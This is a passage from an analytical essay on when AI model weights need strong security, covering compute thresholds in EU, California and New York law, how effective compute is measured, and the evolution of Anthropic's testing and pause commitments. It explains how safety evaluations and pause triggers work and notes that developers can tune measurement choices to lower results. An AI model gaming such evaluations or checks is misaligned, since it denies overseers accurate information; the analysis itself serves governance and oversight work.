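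It is less clear when the duty to protect the weights begins. The Commission's guidelines treat the start of the large pretraining run as the beginning of a model's lifecycle, and the recital on cybersecurity refers to the entire lifecycle. Yet Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The most sensible reading is that a model meant for the European market needs protection from 4 January. A model that the company uses only internally and outside Europe probably isn't covered, even if its weights are an attractive target for theft.

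California's law sensibly bases coverage on planned compute. It applies to a developer that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold, so the developer is covered on 4 January even if it has never trained such a large model before.

Read literally, SB 53 leaves a gap early in training. It defines weights as the parameters of a frontier model, and a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a checkpoint at 8 × 10^25 isn't a frontier model yet. On the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier, the duty wouldn't cover the first 29 days of training. A court would probably reject this reading, since nobody could "initiate" the training of a frontier model if the model didn't become one until weeks later.

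The word "unreleased" is ambiguous. It could mean the weights of models that the company hasn't launched, or any weights that it hasn't published, including those of a publicly available model like Claude. The second meaning is more likely, because SB 53 defines "deploy" for launching a model and uses a different word here. Under the first meaning, the duty would also end on launch day, which would make no sense as a defence against theft.

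New York uses the same definitions, so the same arguments apply there from January. It also bans developing a model without a disclosure statement, which makes it a little clearer that the legislature meant the law to cover models in training.

None of these laws solves the problem of long lead times. In the example, the weights would be exposed for months even if the upgrade began with pretraining. SB 1047 would have done better by requiring protection before training began, so a developer that wasn't ready would have had to wait. Under California's current law, a company that has already trained a frontier model must have a plan in force when it starts the next one. The company could promise in that plan not to start a larger run until the stronger protection is working, but the law doesn't require it to.

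### Who can change the numbers

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers keep using more compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research showing that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. At that rate, a company whose largest training run uses a tenth of the threshold will reach it in about a year and a half.

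Suppose five hypothetical companies have largest runs of 3 × 10^24, 10^25, 3 × 10^25, 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Only the last is above 10^26. If they all increase their compute 4.5-fold each year, three are above it after one year and four after two. Their order hasn't changed, and the third-place company still uses a tenth of the leader's compute, but it now has the same legal status as the leader. Cheaper computing adds to the effect because more companies can afford large runs.

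Lawmakers have given different bodies the power to respond.

| Rule | Who can change the compute threshold |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology by 1 January 2027 and after |
| New York RAISE Act | The legislature, with yearly advice from the new office from 1 January 2028 |
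| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The Under Secretary of Commerce, but only upwards |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | The Commerce Department |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027 |

An agency can usually act faster than a legislature and knows more about the subject. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that companies can challenge an agency's definition in court on grounds that wouldn't work against a statute. American federal agencies have become more vulnerable to such challenges since the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. It therefore helps a lot if the statute clearly gives the agency the power to define the term.

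The power to update a compute threshold evidently doesn't ensure prompt updates. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but the figure was still 10^25 in April 2026, when many more models were about to pass it.

California's Department of Technology can only advise, but its instructions are unusually good. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test for this is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are similar to the requirements that a security trigger be early and measurable. The department must also recommend updates that keep the law aimed at the frontier, which will usually mean raising a compute threshold.

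Raising the compute threshold exempts companies that have fallen behind the leaders, but it doesn't make their models any safer. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so for weight security, the case for lowering the threshold is at least as strong. The FRONTIER Act would not let the Under Secretary lower it.

The final version of SB 1047 covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million at market prices. The amount of compute needed to meet this second threshold would have risen automatically as computing got cheaper. According to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, the cost threshold made no difference in the short term, because a run above 10^26 FLOP already cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's lower price for computing, the bill would have applied only above about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If that price then halved, the threshold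 would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, without anyone deciding that models below it were safe.

An earlier version of the same bill, which the California Senate passed in May 2024, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. A developer with better algorithms would thus have reached the threshold with less compute. The comparison would have been hard to make, because no deployed model in 2024 had used 10^26 operations. Legislators later replaced the performance clause with the $100 million floor, which exempted models that cost less to train.

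## Effective compute: definition and measurement

Effective compute is the compute that a fixed baseline method would need to match a new model's performance. It quantifies the comparison in the clause that legislators dropped from SB 1047, which would have measured each new model against one trained by 2024 methods. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and the baseline method would have needed 10^26 to do equally well, the model's effective compute is 10^26 FLOP and its efficiency gain is tenfold. Better algorithms and data raise effective compute just as extra chips do, so more efficient training alone won't take a model below an effective compute threshold.

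### From loss back to compute

The baseline is a training recipe that the developer has stopped changing, including its architecture, dataset and settings. The developer trains models of several sizes with it, measures their loss on a chosen set of test text, and fits the scaling curve given earlier, L = E + A × C^(−α), where E is the loss that training can't remove. Effective compute needs the reverse of that curve, so the developer solves for C:

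C_eff = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

It then measures the new model's loss on the same text and substitutes it for L. With the invented numbers from earlier (E = 1.70, α = 0.15, and a loss of 2.00 at 10^24 FLOP), the baseline reaches a loss of 1.85 at 10^26 FLOP. A new model that reaches 1.85 with only 10^25 FLOP therefore has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP.

When the baseline and the new model use equal compute, A cancels out. If R is the reducible loss, L − E, then:

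efficiency gain = (R_baseline / R_new)^(1/α)

The exponent 1/α makes this formula very sensitive to small differences in either input, as the table shows. If reducible loss falls as C^(−0.05), then 1/α is 20, and a model with 5% less reducible loss has a gain of (1/0.95)^20, or about 2.8.

| Reduction in reducible loss | Gain if α = 0.04 | Gain if α = 0.05 | Gain if α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
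| 5% | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 6% | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

If the baseline's reducible loss is 0.15, 1% of that is 0.0015, less than a thousandth of the total loss. The scaling exponent is also uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 from its own runs and cites values from 0.092 to 0.154 in other work. A 5% reduction in reducible loss is a 1.7-fold gain in effective compute if the exponent is 0.093 and 1.4-fold if it is 0.154.

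Nobody can observe E directly, and an error in it matters just as much. For example, if the baseline loss is 1.85, the new model's loss is 1.8425, the exponent is 0.05 and E is 1.70, the reducible loss has fallen by 5% and the gain is 2.8-fold. If E is instead 1.60, the reducible loss has fallen by only 3% and the gain is 1.8-fold.

### Benchmark scores in place of loss

Loss is a poor measure of post-training, which can make a model much better at solving problems but slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The formula would then show no gain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used effective compute to decide when a model needed full testing. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on datasets relevant to dangerous abilities, such as coding and science, but called this method "an open research question" and said it might replace the method. It had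 no metric for improvements made after pretraining, so it counted the months over which they had accumulated.

Scores on tasks do capture post-training, but any one benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models score close to zero on it and strong ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their formula is:

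score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(M − D)))

M is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting all the scores together makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

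Converting ability into effective compute also requires k, which measures how much ability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. If two models use equal compute and their abilities differ by ΔM, the more able model has e^(ΔM/k) times the effective compute of the other. Ho and Denain's team had enough data to estimate k for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The estimates were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168.

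OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 2.28 on the scale, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, scores 1.77. The gap of 0.51 corresponds to a 21-fold gain in effective compute at the average k, 13-fold at the highest and 70-fold at the lowest. The index captures a jump that a count of training operations almost entirely misses, but the size of the jump is uncertain by a factor of five.

A company could avoid most of that uncertainty by setting its trigger as an index score without converting it into FLOP. This seems the better choice, though scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method to get better-justified intervals (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

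### How fast methods improve

A regulator without access to a company's baseline could multiply the company's raw compute by an industry-wide rate of progress. This requires the rate to be reliable, and researchers have estimated it in several ways.

The usual historical reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It fits a scaling law to about 231 published models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. The scaling law lets each parameter and each training token count for more every year. The result covers only pretraining and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 paper, calls one critique of this assumption potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal",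 because correcting the assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

The 2025 benchmark paper tracked how the ability of leading models rose after adjusting for their compute. Other researchers trained models with old and new recipes side by side, which removes much of the guesswork about what published models had in common. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Its largest training runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of Europe's legal threshold. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated the results to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of notable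 models in 2023.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Published models, text prediction | About 3 times (1.8–5.3; later data widened this to 1.5–64) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Published models, combined benchmarks | About 6 times (1–50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | About 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, not extrapolated | 1.57 times (1.49–1.65) |
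| Epoch AI's review | Its author's judgment, including post-training | About 10 times (2–50, with 80% confidence) |

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that all the improvements of the period together reduced the compute needed by less than 100-fold at small scale, but by about 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 2023 compute. Two changes accounted for 88% of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text. Because both save more as compute grows, a multiplier measured on small models can be far too low for a frontier run. However, the extrapolation is very long, and the result is sensitive to the LSTM's fitted exponent.

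Gundlach and colleagues also show that measured efficiency gains depend heavily on the choice of baseline. For a series of sparse Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary Transformers. A threshold of "10^26 effective FLOP" is therefore meaningless without a stated baseline.

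Multiplying the gains from individual improvements doesn't give a reliable estimate of effective compute either. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model designs, which would multiply to 44-fold, but the joint rate of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9-fold where the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold. In both cases, a developer that multiplied the savings from each new technique would have overstated effective compute almost threefold, so it has to test the whole recipe together.

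The evidence supports a rate of several times a year at the frontier, but not a more exact figure. Estimates can also agree without measuring the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that two of the three similar figures it collects concern the cost of training, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model, which is irrelevant to a training threshold.

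### Where the measure breaks down

The formula breaks down as the new model's loss approaches E, because effective compute then goes to infinity. In the earlier example, a loss of 1.72 corresponds to about 7 × 10^31 FLOP and a loss of 1.71 to about 7 × 10^33, so a difference of 0.01 in loss changes the result a hundredfold. At 1.70 or below, effective compute is undefined, because no amount of compute would get the old method to that loss. Even well before that point, the estimate depends on extrapolating the baseline curve far beyond any actual run of the old method, and nobody will spend a frontier budget on an outdated method to check it.

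Developers can replace an old baseline with a newer one and multiply together the gains measured against each baseline. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies already re-measure progress every few months. Updating the baseline keeps each comparison realistic, but errors compound. If six comparisons are each 10% too low, the final figure is a little over half of what it should be.

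The choice of test data can reverse a result. In Patel and Han's experiment, a dataset called the Pile looked much worse than an older one made from web pages linked on Reddit. The Pile contains scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, which probably help little with simple English questions. Patel and Han say that coding or problem-solving tests would have given very different multipliers. Scientific papers and code may be the data that matters for a security trigger.

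Progress is also uneven across skills, so an average can hide a large gain in a dangerous one. If a developer averages the logarithm of effective compute over four equally weighted skills, a tenfold gain in biology with no gain in the other three counts as only a 1.8-fold gain overall. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. A company worried about biological weapons should therefore calculate effective compute for biology separately, although the results will be noisier because they rest on fewer tests.

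A model's effective compute depends on how many tokens the testers allow, because the same weights can score differently with different amounts of inference. Part of o1's 21-fold gain, for example, comes from longer reasoning. The developer therefore has to set a token budget for the test, and for weight security that budget should be as large as the one a thief would use.

Effective compute can overstate how efficiently a distilled model was trained, but it still works for setting security requirements. A student model can match a much more expensive teacher, so its training appears extraordinarily efficient, even though its developer couldn't have reached that ability without the teacher. Epoch AI's review says that the definition breaks down somewhat here. But a thief who steals the student gets the ability however the developer produced it. A student that performs as well as its teacher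 has the same effective compute and so gets the same protection, whereas a threshold based on raw compute could miss it.

### Choices that only the developer sees

The company chooses the baseline, the test data, the weight given to each skill, the fitted curve and when to measure. A company that wanted a low figure could get one without falsifying anything, by choosing a steeper curve, giving more weight to skills that had barely improved, or measuring a checkpoint before the last part of pretraining, when the loss usually drops. Changing the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, also changes the loss per token, so the company has to convert it to loss per character or byte before comparing models. Each of these decisions can be defensible, and together they could easily change the result by a factor of two.

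Benchmark indices are less prone to this problem because outsiders can run public tests on a released model without knowing how much compute it used. Companies also like to advertise high scores, so if they tune their models to the tests, a security trigger will fire too early rather than too late. This protection is weaker when the index is private. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

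METR's recent work at Anthropic is the best available test of outside checking. It concerned the speed of progress on this index rather than effective compute, but checking effective compute would raise much the same problems. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main result, that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

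Readers can't settle this question themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR itself lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

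Wording matters most when a result is close to a threshold. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the test is whether progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though they agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Both statements about the number are accurate, but a sharp threshold separates 1.97 from 2.03, and the measurement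 isn't precise enough to distinguish them.

Companies could allow better checking without publishing trade secrets. Before training starts, a company could give an auditor its baseline curve and the results behind it, and the auditor could keep the test data and run the measurement. This would prevent the company from changing the method after seeing the result, but the exponent would still be uncertain, and the tests would need replacing as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

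### A forecast until training begins

A developer can measure effective compute only once it has a model to test. Before a run, it has only a forecast, which is the planned compute multiplied by an expected efficiency gain. For a planned run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a two-year-old baseline, the forecast is 7.4 × 10^25 at Patel and Han's rate, 2.7 × 10^26 at a threefold yearly gain, and 3 × 10^27 at Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold yearly gain. Whether a trigger at 10^26 effective FLOP applies to this run therefore depends on which estimate the developer accepts.

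A developer can estimate its efficiency gains more accurately by testing its new recipe on small models than by using an industry average, but these tests can underestimate gains that grow with scale. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a technique that yields a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25. For the run planned above, a forecast based on the small test would be 3.3 × 10^25 effective FLOP, while a fourfold gain would give 1.2 × 10^26.

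Past trends are a poor fallback for estimating effective compute when those trends change. Ho and Denain's team found that the ability of frontier models rose by about 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by about 0.69 units a year afterwards. At their average k, a one-year forecast that assumed the old trend would have underestimated effective compute by a factor of about seven.

The forecast improves during pretraining, because the developer can compare each checkpoint with the baseline curve. By then it is too late to start a year-long security upgrade, so a company should plan for the high end of its earlier forecast.

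## Anthropic's effective-compute rules for testing and pausing

A company that measures effective compute during a training run can stop the run if the model comes to need stronger security than the company has. Anthropic adopted such rules in September 2023 and removed the last of them in February 2026. It published the numbers behind the rules and later listed the times it had failed to follow them, so outsiders can see fairly well how they worked in practice.

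### The 2023 rules

Anthropic (2023) set out the rules in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own security measures for storing weights. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, which required protection against opportunistic attackers. A model would need ASL-3 if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. ASL-3 security had to make theft unlikely for attackers without state backing and expensive for states.

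Anthropic promised to have this security in place before it trained a model that needed it. Tests of finished models would come too late, so it committed to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to test every three months, to catch improvements made after pretraining.

The tests had to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a 6x safety buffer, so a model that barely triggered the warning would need six times as much effective compute to acquire the dangerous capability.

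If a model reached the test's warning threshold and ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would apply that security and continue training. If the security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write a better test, update the policy and resume. If the model was in fact close to having dangerous capabilities, training would stay paused until the security was in place.

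If the model had already overshot, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights. Senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of security, would then decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights.

Under the policy, Anthropic judged a model by what a thief could do with it, which is the right test for security. A model counted as ASL-3 if post-training for less than 1% of its training cost would give it the dangerous ability. The model's refusals did not affect its classification, because a thief could almost certainly remove them within that budget.

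### What a 6x buffer allows

Suppose a model scores just below the alarm threshold. The dangerous ability would then appear at about 6 times that model's effective compute, and the next tests are due at 4 times. Training can continue during those tests until effective compute has grown by another factor of 1.5 (6/4).

If a single run uses compute at a constant rate, its total compute grows in proportion to time. A run that reaches its test on day 20 therefore reaches the 1.5x limit 10 days later, on day 30, while a run that reaches its test on day 60 has 30 days, until day 90.

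The sixteen-week run in the earlier example shows how tight this can be. In the table, it is on course for sixteen times the effective compute of the last tested model, which barely avoided setting off the alarm.

| Day of the run | Effective compute, relative to the last tested model | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1x | The run matches the last tested model |
| 28 | 4x | Tests are due |
| 42 | 6x | The feared ability may appear |
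| 84 | 12x | Eight weeks have passed since the tests came due |
| 112 | 16x | The run ends |

The developer in that example needed two weeks for serious tests, which would just fit. But it also needed six weeks of post-training first, and by the end of those eight weeks the run would be at twice the danger point. Anthropic planned to fine-tune mid-run checkpoints only partly and rely on the buffer to cover the rest. It said it might fine-tune them fully at higher safety levels, and might also test at every doubling. Testing at 2x would let compute triple before the run reached the danger point, so a run tested on day 20 would have 40 more days. In the table's example, the tests would be due on day 14, leaving four weeks, which is still too little for full post-training.

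The assumption of steady growth is also optimistic. Loss usually drops towards the end of pretraining, so the measured 4x may come late in the run, and little extra compute could then use up much of the remaining 1.5x.

The buffer looks small compared with the time it takes to build security. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes the company's estimate that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, a 6x buffer lasts about six months, and the 1.5x that remains in the worst case lasts about six weeks. A company that needed a year to upgrade its security would need a 35x buffer or have to pause training for months. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

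### Looser tests and a pause at 1x

Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, split testing into two stages, and two minor updates in 2025 kept them. Anthropic would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully. A model qualified if automated tests in risky fields showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. It then needed a full assessment, which Anthropic wanted to finish within about a month.

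Anthropic replaced the fixed 6x buffer with a requirement to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold unless widely accessible post-training methods improved surprisingly fast. If it couldn't make that argument, it had to treat the model as dangerous. Putting the burden of proof on the company was an improvement, but the policy no longer set a numerical margin. If a model was barely below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than another 4x, but didn't have to.

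Testing on the new timings could easily overrun the old 1.5x buffer. A month of testing fits within it only if the run is at least 60 days old when the tests begin. In the table's example, a month of testing lasts from day 28 to day 58 of the run, by which time the model has 8.3 times the effective compute of the last tested model.

The six-month interval could also use up the old buffer. Anthropic informally estimated, in a figure Stein-Perlman also quotes, that post-training improvements were worth about a threefold increase in effective compute per year, or 1.3x over three months and 1.7x over six. A model could stay just under both the compute and time limits and still have the equivalent of nearly seven times the last tested model's effective compute before a full assessment was due. With the old three-month interval, it would have been about 5.3x, just inside the buffer.

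The policy also had a rule for a model that needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic could provide it. The company could keep such a model under interim measures, for example on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no interim measure was good enough, it would delete the weights. Meanwhile, it would not train any equally capable model. It would track each new model's effective compute during pretraining and pause if this reached 1x that of the model that needed ASL-3 security.

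Suppose the inadequately protected model has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, and the next run uses a recipe twice as efficient as the baseline. The run would have to pause after 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This rule is easier to apply than a test for dangerous abilities, because the developer only has to compare the new model with one it already has. It also keeps the company from making the problem worse while it improves its security.

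But a pause at 1x leaves no buffer, because by then the new checkpoint is already about as dangerous as the model that needed the protection, or more dangerous if post-training has improved since. The rule also has no effect until the company has trained its first dangerous model.

The pause rule probably had little chance to stop anything, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and the rule didn't cover any higher level. In the same month, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explains in its changelog that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (prompting that gets a model past its safeguards) than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but the change shows that a company can satisfy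 a pause rule by lowering the required level of security as well as by strengthening its protections.

### What Anthropic said had gone wrong

When Anthropic replaced its 2023 rules, it reviewed how well it had followed them. According to its log of policy updates, the latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. The company had also changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which it blamed on ambiguous wording. Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Tests in one domain, which the log doesn't name, hadn't been explicitly designed to establish the 6x buffer. Anthropic judged that these problems posed minimal risk.

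Three days make little difference, but Anthropic added that the three-month schedule had led its teams to test often when they should have been improving their methods. It gave this as its reason for moving to a six-month schedule.

The missing buffer matters much more. To establish one, testers have to show that a model at the alarm threshold would still lack the feared ability if it had six times the effective compute. Nobody has that larger model yet, so testers can either extrapolate from smaller models, which is unreliable for particular abilities, or wait for the larger model, which gives them the answer too late. Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered this acceptable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. In its changelog, it called the science of evaluations "not currently mature enough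 to make confident predictions" about the size of the buffer.

Weak elicitation also uses up the buffer. If better prompting is equivalent to doubling effective compute, a nominal 6x buffer shrinks to 3x, less than the 4x between tests. Reasoning training, with its roughly tenfold gain on hard maths and science questions, could use up the whole buffer at once.

Anthropic rated the risk of substantial under-elicitation as low. Stein-Perlman didn't believe this, noting that Anthropic had written in its own report on Claude 3 that it expected to have "substantially under-elicited" the model. An Anthropic employee replied that the under-elicitation was significant, but that the model was too far below the thresholds for it to matter. Stein-Perlman agreed that better elicitation probably wouldn't have taken the model over a threshold. Distance from the thresholds was a good defence in 2024, but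 it gets weaker as models approach them.

### What replaced the rules

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and rewrote the whole policy. Four revisions followed, and the last, version 3.4 of 8 July 2026, appears to be current.

| | 2023 | 2024–2025 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts an assessment | 4x effective compute, or three months | 4x effective compute, or six months of post-training gains | A report every three to six months, plus extra analysis of some models |
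| Margin for error | 6x | Informal forecasts | No fixed margin |
| What stops training | An alarm before the next level's security is ready | 1x the effective compute of a model that lacks required ASL-3 security | No fixed rule, apart from commitments that depend on competitors |

In regular Risk Reports, Anthropic has to describe its models' abilities and its protections, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company can change and doesn't treat as hard commitments. Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Protection at around RAND's SL4 now appears only in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

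The revisions didn't restore any of the old numbers. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause when no rule required it to. Later changes let the trust that oversees the company request outside reviews and required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted a public report. Effective compute now appears mainly in a footnote on what doubling the speed of AI progress would mean. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, that year's progress is 9x, and a year at double speed would bring 81x.

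For weight security, the biggest change is that nothing in the new schedule depends on pretraining. The reports cover models Anthropic has deployed publicly or internally. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discusses unreleased models and a review before internal deployment, but by then the weights have probably been worth stealing for weeks.

The reports can also omit the kind of model a terrorist would most want. An internal model has to appear in them only if it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. If an internal model were newly good at designing pathogens but no riskier in those two respects, Anthropic wouldn't have to report on it until release. The weights would still have ASL-3 protection, but nothing would require the company to assess whether that was enough.

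Anthropic has met some of the Roadmap's goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met a goal for automated testing of its misuse safeguards, almost three months early. In April it had met a goal to launch "moonshot" research projects on security. But launching a project is much easier than meeting a security level, and the old rules would have kept training paused until the required security was in place.

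### The argument over the change

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two main reasons for the rewrite. One is that the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but those results aren't enough to establish that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A 6x buffer was supposed to allow time for testing, but a buffer of that size can't cover a trial that lasts longer than a generation of models.

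The other reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It also doubts that any company could meet the highest security levels alone, and cites RAND's judgment that SL5 was out of reach.

Both arguments have some force. Competition is a reason not to promise a pause, and poor measurement is a reason to give up a precise buffer, though a cautious company could equally have widened the buffer. Neither argument explains why Anthropic dropped the fourfold interval, which requires no estimate of where the danger begins. The interval does require a consistent measure of effective compute, and Stein-Perlman had objected in 2024 that Anthropic could only infer effective compute from benchmarks, which are noisy.

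Stein-Perlman had also warned that the 2024 rules were looser than they looked, because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. If it checked at five and a half months and again two months later, the six-month limit would pass between checks. He thought six months was fine for the models of the time, but wanted tests on the final model before release once models were closer to being dangerous.

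In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI gave version 3 a mixed assessment. They objected that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and pointed out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. But they had already thought a real pause unlikely, and they preferred honesty about this to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also valued the reporting on internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote more bluntly that the company can change the policy at any time, so it depends on trust.

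Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's reasons. If crossing a threshold means a disruptive pause, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a strong incentive to say that it hasn't. The same problem applies to any trigger with serious consequences. A rule with milder consequences should produce more honest assessments, but it also protects the weights less when the assessment is bad.

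This argument gained some support in November 2026. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, "based on what we expect from future models", according to a securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Under the 2025 policy, a model that crossed the nearest equivalent threshold would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which had to stop state attackers. Under version 3.4, the announcement didn't oblige Anthropic to reach any particular security level, so making it was much less burdensome for the company.

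No published rule appears to have required the six-week delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced later that month. At the same time, Amodei proposed a law that would make training past certain thresholds conditional on matching security. The law would restore something close to the promise Anthropic had dropped in February, and would apply it to Anthropic's competitors as well.

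## Margins over the current frontier

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay training are frontier-relative, meaning that they depend on how the company compares with its competitors instead of on a fixed number. The simplest frontier-relative trigger uses compute, and might require SL4 for any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Heim and Koessler described a threshold like this in 2024 as an alternative to a fixed number that regulators have to keep updating.

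### Choosing a reference point

A developer can compare its model with the largest training run or the most capable model, or compare its protections with its competitors'. Each comparison needs different information.

| Reference point | Example of a rule | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | SL4 for any run with at least 10% of its compute | Its own planned compute and the largest run of any rival |
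| Most capable model | SL4 for any model within 10 points of the best score on a capability index | Its own model's score and the best rival score, including those of unreleased models |
| Competitors' safeguards | Security at least as strong as that of any rival with a similar model | What rivals' models can do and how well rivals protect them |

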